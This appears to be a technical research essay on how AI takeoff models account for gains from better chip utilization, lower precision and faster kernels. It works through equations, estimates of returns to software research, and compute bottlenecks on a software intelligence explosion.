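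Suppose a training run needs 10²⁵ FLOP, and better kernels raise its MFU from 20% to 40%. The run finishes in half the time and costs half as much, but it still performs 10²⁵ FLOP. A study that measures efficiency by the FLOP required would show no progress, while one that measures it by time or cost would show efficiency doubling.

Lower precision can even make training look less efficient in a study that measures compute in FLOPs, because a multiplication counts as one FLOP whether it uses 16 bits or 4. If 4-bit training runs 1.5 times as fast but needs 13% more training to reach the same loss, the developer gets the result about 1.3 times as fast. The study would find only that the result takes 13% more compute.

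The same method can also exaggerate progress. If switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts cuts training FLOP to a third but lowers MFU from 40% to 20%, a FLOP-based study would record a threefold improvement, although training is only 1.5 times as fast.

A faster kernel sometimes shows up in FLOP-based data, but only by mistake. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training FLOP, researchers can estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed utilization. If a faster kernel doubles the real utilization but the assumption stays the same, the estimate is half the true figure, and the kernel's gain is mistaken for a better algorithm.

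### How a model can miss a gain or count it twice

Takeoff models multiply some measure of physical compute by some measure of software. Whether they count a faster kernel correctly depends on the combination. Suppose a lab doubles its utilization and changes nothing else:

| Measure of physical compute | Measure of software | Gain recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chips' rated peak | FLOP needed for a fixed result | 1 (missed) |
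| FLOP actually performed | FLOP needed for a fixed result | 2 (correct) |
| Chips' rated peak | Chip time needed for a fixed result | 2 (correct) |
| FLOP actually performed | Chip time needed for a fixed result | 4 (counted twice) |

In the last case, the lab performs twice as many FLOP per day, so physical compute doubles. Each result also takes half the chip time, so software doubles too. The model multiplies the two and records a fourfold gain from a twofold improvement. Measuring software by cost can also make cheaper chips count as better software.

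A modeler could avoid both errors by giving utilization its own term:

effective compute = rated peak × running time × utilization × software efficiency

If a takeoff model had a separate term for utilization, software efficiency would cover only changes in the FLOP needed for a fixed result. Modelers could also easily set a different limit for each, since utilization has a fixed ceiling but better algorithms might improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude. A model that combines the two could treat a short burst of kernel improvements as a trend that continues for years.

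### What each model includes

None of the main models has such a term:

| Model | What "software" covers | Utilization | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's framework (2023) | Algorithms for training AI | No separate term, in effect constant | No separate term |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | Effective FLOP per physical FLOP | Absent, new chips count at rated peak | Part of the limit on hardware |
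| Forethought's model (2025) | Everything except added compute | Included by definition but not estimated | Included by definition but not estimated |
| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Algorithms and data | No separate term | No separate term |

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. Software doubles when algorithms use physical FLOP twice as efficiently. Most measurements in particular fields suggested a doubling every one to two years, but Davidson chose a more cautious 2.5 years. None of the three factors depends on how fully the chips are used, so the framework in effect holds utilization constant.

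This software trend starts slowly but speeds up as AI gradually takes over the research. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years when AI is five years from being able to automate all cognitive tasks, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, when it is one year away.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation would affect the economy. It cites studies in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, and its software term initially grows by 70% per year. For hardware, it uses the H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the chip's dense 16-bit peak, with no allowance for utilization. Epoch AI cuts its estimate of the world's initial compute for running AI by a factor of ten, because developers are unlikely to be able to use all of it. But it makes this cut only once, at the start, and better kernels can't reverse it later.

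*GATE* includes precision in its limit on hardware, which Epoch AI bases on the energy efficiency of 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI puts that efficiency at about 17 times that of 16-bit arithmetic. The limit therefore leaves room for gains from lower precision, but the model applies hardware improvements only to newly bought chips. In reality, a company that already owns B200s can switch them from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic with new software.

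Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the broadest definition of software. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts algorithms, data, fine-tuning and every other source of progress except more compute. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves by an equally useful amount. Gains from better serving code meet this definition. But the paper's estimate of how fast software improves starts from the FLOP needed to train image recognition models, so its data largely exclude such gains.

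The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, multiplies training compute by software efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) covers research in more detail than the other models do, including "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and it doesn't model AI's effect on chip design or production.

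The group has since changed how it estimates when AI will automate coding. The first version extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. This changes the estimate of how much effective compute automated coding requires, but adds no term for how well companies use their chips.

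### Forethought's estimates of speed and limits

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought simulates one that starts when AI can fully automate AI research. By its definition, each human researcher is then replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation draws its inputs from wide ranges, and the room for improvement is in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten:

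| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

Forethought based its estimate of the initial speedup partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their direct estimates imply a speedup of about 10 times, while their estimates for separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply 28 times. A simple economic calculation gives 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, in part because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

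Returns to software research measure how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the figure is above 1. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Forethought raises this figure to 4 to account for more capable models and for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers it to 1.2 because compute would no longer be growing and good ideas would become harder to find. None of these adjustments concerns better use of the hardware.

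Training could also become more efficient. A human's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which leaves roughly 4 orders of magnitude of improvement (with a range of 2 to 6) before AI learns as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is inefficient. People see relatively little data in a lifetime, spend only part of their time studying relevant material, and have to communicate through language.

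With these inputs, the simulation gives a 57% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, a 41% chance that it would compress that much into four months, and an 18% chance that it would compress at least ten years into one. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress at recent rates. Forethought warns that these results depend heavily on guesswork and that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

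Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) separately estimates that software could improve by about 12 OOMs. It assumes a future model that takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 5 OOMs more than a human uses in a lifetime of learning. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs for the inefficiency of human learning gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Because the two estimates share their most speculative part, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Forethought notes that gains other than training efficiency would raise the total somewhat, and better use of hardware is one such gain.

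### How the hardware gain compares

The middle estimate for a leading lab was that better use of its existing chips could make training 1.8 times as fast, with a high estimate of 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, these are about 0.26 and 0.56 OOMs. The table shows how much of the distances in the takeoff models such gains would cover:

| Distance | Size | Covered by a 1.8-fold gain | Covered by a 3.6-fold gain |
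|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of recent AI progress (Forethought) | 3 OOMs | 9% | 19% |
| From automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them (Davidson) | 4 OOMs | 6% | 14% |
| Default limit on software progress (GATE) | 4 OOMs | 6% | 14% |
| Room for software improvement, low case (Forethought) | 6 OOMs | 4% | 9% |
| Separate estimate of software room (Forethought) | 12 OOMs | 2% | 5% |

The gain can also be expressed as months of progress. Forethought estimates that the effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold per year, and that half of this progress came from software. At that rate, a 1.8-fold gain equals three months of overall progress, and a 3.6-fold gain almost seven.

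The 1.8-fold gain would be worth far less time during a software intelligence explosion. If software progress became eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, it would cover four orders of magnitude per year, and the gain would equal about three weeks of progress.

### The case that the omission matters

Better kernels could come before the other gains in these models. In Davidson's framework, software progress speeds up as AI automates more of the research. AI agents can already write good kernels, so a company could get much of the gain from better kernels while people still do most of its research.

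The gain could also come much faster than software usually improves. A 1.8-fold improvement would take about 25 months at Davidson's assumed pace for software, 10 months at *GATE*'s initial rate, and 6 months at the recent rate that Forethought assumes. If a lab achieved it in six months on top of its usual progress, software would improve at five times the normal pace in Davidson's framework and twice the normal pace in Forethought's. The worry that takeoff models spread sudden gains over a slow trend therefore applies more to Davidson's 2023 framework than to the newer models.

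Some of the largest gains could come in the work that matters most for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to generating training data, and 5–10% to running its AI researchers. Experiments often use new model designs whose kernels nobody has tuned. Generating data and running AI researchers depend on decode, where utilization is lowest.

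### The case that it is lost in the noise

The models' other inputs are uncertain by far more than a factor of two. Forethought's high estimate of the room for software improvement is ten billion times its low estimate. *GATE* gives a plausible range of 50 to 10⁸ for the limit on software progress. Its default for that limit is 10⁴ in a table but 10⁵ in the text explaining it, and this tenfold discrepancy is larger than the high estimate of the gain from better hardware use.

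Researchers also disagree about software's share of past AI progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists estimates from 5% to about 50%. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, software improves 2.2-fold per year at a 35% share and 3.2-fold at a 50% share. Over two years, this difference compounds to a factor of 2, slightly more than the middle estimate for hardware use.

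The effect on takeoff itself would also be modest. Ignoring AI's help with research, Davidson estimates that effective compute would grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude per year and that takeoff would last eight years. At that rate, a 1.8-fold gain during takeoff would shorten it by six months. In the full simulations, which include AI's help, the middle 80% of takeoff lengths range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. If the gain came before takeoff, takeoff would start sooner but last about as long.

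Labs may well have made most of the available improvements to hardware use by the time AI can automate all AI research. In Forethought's model, those improvements would then raise the starting point of an intelligence explosion but add little to its speed.

For these reasons, the omission probably doesn't change the models' main conclusions about how fast or how far takeoff could go. It matters more for forecasts of events that may be only a year away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher (AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff) into 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

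The main reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their forecasting methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

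Three to seven months of extra progress would significantly change a forecast this short, but adding it to the new dates could count the same gain twice. METR estimated Anthropic's overall pace, which already includes any help faster kernels have given the company in training better models sooner. The dates would move earlier only if chip use improved faster than that pace already implies.

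## Is the gain a single step or part of a compounding loop?

Using existing chips more fully gives a one-time increase in capacity. AI systems that do research could amplify that increase, but how much would depend on whether software research can speed itself up, which better utilization alone can't bring about.

### A one-time gain

Utilization and precision both have hard limits, so a company can collect these gains only once. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, as Forethought estimates it recently has, a gain of factor M brings progress forward by:

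years = log₁₀(M)

At tenfold growth per year, a factor of 2 is worth 3.6 months and a factor of 5 is worth 8.4 months. A company that doubles its utilization will still be 3.6 months ahead of its old path two years later, because its growth rate hasn't changed. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, in which the rate itself changes. If growth rose permanently from tenfold to twelvefold per year, the company would take about four years to gain a similar lead, but the lead would keep growing.

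### What a research loop adds

Now suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, so that more effective compute means more research. Let C be the stock of chips, which stays fixed, M the gain from using them more fully, and S the efficiency of the software in every other respect. Effective compute is M × C × S, and software improves at this speed:

dS/dt = k × (M × C × S)^a × S^(1−b)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a describes how much progress increases when more research is done at once. If a is 1, doubling the research doubles the progress, and a lower value means some of the work is duplicated. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, are a divided by b.

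Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply them to AI. Collecting the terms in S gives:

dS/dt = k × (M × C)^a × S^(1+a−b)

M now appears only in the multiplier at the front, so from the day the gain arrives, software follows the same path it would have without the gain, but M^a times as fast.

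**When r is below 1,** software keeps improving at a falling percentage rate. After a long time t, S is roughly proportional to t^(1/(b−a)). Moving along the path M^a times as fast is like having M^a times as long, so S ends up higher by a factor of M^(a/(b−a)), which equals M^(r/(1−r)). Multiplying by M itself gives the total effect on effective compute:

long-run gain = M^(1/(1−r))

Following the gain around the loop gives the same result. Using the chips M times as fully eventually raises software by a factor of M^r. The better software allows more research, which raises software by a further factor of M^(r²), and so on. The exponents 1 + r + r² + … add up to 1/(1−r).

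Take r = 0.5, with a = 1 and b = 2, and a gain of M = 3. The exponent on S is then zero, so software improves by a fixed amount each year. If that amount equals the starting level, the results are:

| Years after the gain | Software without the gain | Software with it | Effective compute, relative to no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 28 | 8.4 |
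| Long run | | 3 times as high | 9 |

A threefold gain eventually becomes ninefold, but this is still a level effect, since growth slows down with or without it.

**When r is above 1,** each doubling of software takes less time than the last, and S becomes infinite at a finite date. The gain divides the time to that date by M^a.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example with a = 1. One AI researcher writes one paper per month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and so on, for a total of 8 months. If better kernels let the company start with three researchers, the first doubling takes 0.67 months and the total falls to 2.7 months.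 If duplicated work lowers a to 0.5, a threefold gain would shorten the 8 months only to 4.6.

Nothing real becomes infinite, and Ord treats the date when the equation does as a sign that something outside it must start to control growth before then. Ord also shows that with a small change to the equation, replacing the power of S with S × log(S), growth is still faster than exponential but no longer reaches infinity at a finite date.

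### Can better utilization start an explosion?

M can't raise r from below 1 to above 1, because r is the ratio of two exponents and M appears in neither. A company with three times the capacity moves faster toward whatever outcome r implies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which people still do some of the research, and its conditions for an explosion don't include the amount of compute either.

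But the gain can look like an explosion while it is arriving. Suppose r is 0.8 and each doubling of S also raises M by 23%, because better AI systems write better kernels. Together, the two effects are just strong enough for progress to accelerate. If the chips have room for a threefold gain, the acceleration lasts for about five doublings of S. After that, M stops rising and progress slows, as an r of 0.8 implies.

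### Current estimates of r

| Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Training image recognition models | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several fields, while hardware was growing | | 1–4 |
| The same, adjusted for fixed hardware | | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought's takeoff model | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

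The first two rows come from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The fourth and fifth are Eth and Davidson's judgments, and the last is Tadepalli's estimate. Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but nearly all the ranges run from below 1 to above it.

Tadepalli's calculation shows how much depends on a few weak measurements. It divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold per year and staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. The 2.5 combines four estimates that differ widely:

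- The price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, fell 3.2-fold per year. Used alone, this would make r about 1.4.
- A study of innovations in language models attributes nearly all of the improvement from 2012 to 2023 to changes that help more at larger scale. The rest came to only about 9% per year, which would make r about 0.1.
- The other two estimates, from training language models and image recognition models, are close to the combined figure.

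Another problem with the price-based estimate is that it includes gains from better serving software and fuller use of chips, which FLOP-based measures exclude. These gains have a ceiling. If they accounted for a factor of 1.5 per year, the part of the improvement that could continue would be 2.1-fold per year, and r would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. Including these one-time gains could therefore lead us to overestimate how explosive future progress will be.

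Chan and colleagues point out a second upward bias. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. Each new scale of hardware may have offered researchers new easy improvements, and these would stop appearing if the hardware stopped growing. Eth and Davidson halve their range to account for this bias.

Accounting for other omissions could raise the estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They also treat two copies of an AI as equal to one AI that is twice as efficient, though a much smarter researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

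Tadepalli's second condition is that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves explained 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

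### The case for compounding

A company can put the capacity it recovers back into research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens per day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. If expert-level AI needs no more computing to run than today's models, that output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. A 2.2-fold gain in running models, the middle estimate, would raise the 20 million to 44 million.

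It may be hard to find useful work for another 24 million researchers. Experiments are probably a better use of the extra capacity, since each one would finish sooner and the company could run more of them. Better kernels add capacity for both researchers and experiments, whereas hiring more people adds no capacity for experiments.

New chips also reopen the gap between peak and actual speed, as the history of FlashAttention shows, and so do new model designs. AI agents therefore won't run out of kernels to improve after one pass through existing code.

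Fast kernel writing might raise r by lowering b. If it made unusual model designs easier to try, researchers would have more designs to choose from, and good ideas might not get harder to find so quickly. None of the estimates above isolates this effect, so its size is unknown.

### Maintenance and gains that expire

Software gains don't accumulate if each new chip reopens the gap between actual and peak performance. For example, if each chip starts at 35% of peak and engineers raise it to 70%, they will report four twofold gains over four generations. Those gains multiply to 16, but utilization is 70% at the end of each generation. After the first generation, the software work only restores utilization to that level, while the chips themselves become much faster.

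Agents can still make this maintenance much quicker. A chip that runs at 35% for two years and at 70% for the next two averages 52.5%. If agents cut the slow period to one month, the four-year average rises to about 69%, which is 1.3 times as high. Future chips would benefit too, but the gain wouldn't grow from one generation to the next.

If the stock of chips is fixed, only new model designs and new uses would reopen the gap. A company in a real takeoff would probably keep buying chips, so this restriction matters more for the theory than for a forecast. But the speed of any loop that depends on new chips is limited by how fast factories can make them.

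Many efficiency gains are also lost when the method they improved is replaced. A company that makes its standard attention kernel 1.5 times as fast gets nothing from that work after it switches to a model without standard attention. If it then makes the replacement's kernel 1.5 times as fast, its total speedup from kernel work is 1.5 times, not 2.25. Gains from better training data can be lost too, if a larger model needs far more text than a carefully filtered collection contains. Multiplying each year's improvements together can therefore greatly overstate software progress.

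Some gains do last. Companies still use the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, nearly a decade after its introduction. Normalization layers have lasted about as long, and general kernel methods such as tiling have remained useful across several generations of chips. Kernels are among the shortest-lived improvements, but the knowledge of how to write them lasts longer, particularly if agents record it in a form later agents can use.

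### Can research speed up without more chips?

The equation treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that better software may not much reduce the computing these experiments need, and that the simple model would then overstate the case for an explosion.

In the extreme case, experiments limit the rate of progress and better software doesn't reduce the compute they need. The S inside the parentheses of the first equation drops out, and progress can't explode whatever the value of r. Better kernels still help, because they let the same chips run more experiments. The long-run gain in effective compute is M^(1+r), which is 5.2 with r = 0.5 and M = 3, compared with 9 when the full loop operates.

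Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how easily more research labor can make up for a shortage of compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A software explosion is plausible if labor is a good substitute for compute; otherwise, it is possible only if progress would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

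#### Evidence from past innovations

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable innovations showed their full benefit only with a lot of compute. At large scale, the transformer was equivalent to having 10 to 50 times as much compute, but it helped far less in small models. FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary embeddings worked well even in a model with 165 million parameters, where together they were equivalent to 3.5 times as much compute. Josephson roughly estimates that innovations that depend on scale account for about 99% of the total historical gain. Researchers with fixed hardware could therefore keep finding improvements like faster kernels but might miss the larger ones.

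Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much hardware researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took almost no arithmetic in total to develop. Many of these compute the same result more efficiently, so researchers can check them with a few test steps instead of training a whole model.

Such work can still require many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training data structures among chips, took almost no total computation but ran on about 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, roughly equivalent to 50 H100s. Those for FlashAttention used the equivalent of two or three H100s. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the real totals, including failed attempts,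 were higher.

The hardware used per innovation grew 2.14-fold per year. If that continues, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A company with a million B200s could run about 2,000 projects of that size at once. But if the requirement kept growing at the same rate, ten years' worth of progress would raise it about 2,000-fold, and a single project would occupy the whole cluster. Doubling utilization would delay that point by only about 11 months' worth of progress. However, part of the trend may reflect the hardware researchers had available rather than what they needed.

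#### Davidson's replies

Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute would slow research, but doubt that it would stop an intelligence explosion. They argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed cluster can run more experiments every year. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute.

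AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments by checking code for mistakes before running it, choosing tests more carefully and stopping each one as soon as the result is clear. They could put more effort into work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a model.

In a further reply that Josephson discusses, Davidson notes that algorithms have kept improving even though fewer groups can afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than researchers had a few years ago. Both sides can cite DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, despite limits on the chips DeepSeek could buy. But the methods that made this possible work best at large scale, and DeepSeek still had thousands of chips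 to test them on.

The replies are fairly convincing for kernels, where most experiments are short and use little compute. They are weaker for new model designs and training methods, which can look good in small models but fail in large ones. So r could quite possibly be near the low end of Eth and Davidson's adjusted range.

#### The length of training runs

Even experiments that need little compute don't help much if every new model takes months to train. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but that would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the generation time.

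Better use of chips shortens a generation once. At the middle estimate of a 1.8-fold gain, a three-month training run would take 1.7 months if the developer didn't use the extra capacity to train a larger model. To keep shortening generations, developers would have to devote some of their later software gains to speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold improvement in efficiency could make training three times as fast and leave a 10-fold gain for training a larger model.

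If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they all fit into eight months. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path to superhuman AI one to three times as long, so it would slow progress but not stop it. Running the tests and exchanging data between chips also take time, so real runs couldn't keep getting shorter forever.

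### How to tell the two cases apart

A sudden jump in speed fits both explanations. The difference shows up afterward, if the stock of chips stays constant or researchers correct for its growth. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, the starting point Chan and colleagues use. With the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With an r of 0.7, each takes about 35% longer:

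| | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating loop | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Fading gains (r = 0.7) | 4.5 months | 6.1 | 8.2 | 18.8 |

Two or three successive doublings would therefore be much more informative than one. Analysts would also have to track utilization separately. If MFU and tokens per chip rise quickly and then level off while other software progress returns to its old pace, the gain was a single step. If doublings keep getting shorter after utilization has leveled off, something other than utilization is compounding.

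Output figures from AI companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that delegating work to AI is speeding up its development. If output jumps after a new model comes out, the previous model may have helped build a better successor, which would be a compounding loop. But the company may instead have trained the new model on a much larger cluster, and AI-written code did little to speed up that cluster's construction.

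Comparing teams with different amounts of compute would help separate the two. If a team adds many AI researchers but no chips and keeps finding improvements that work in large models, experiments aren't a tight limit. They are a tight limit if the team's progress levels off until it gets more chips. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, because outsiders can't estimate r well without those figures.
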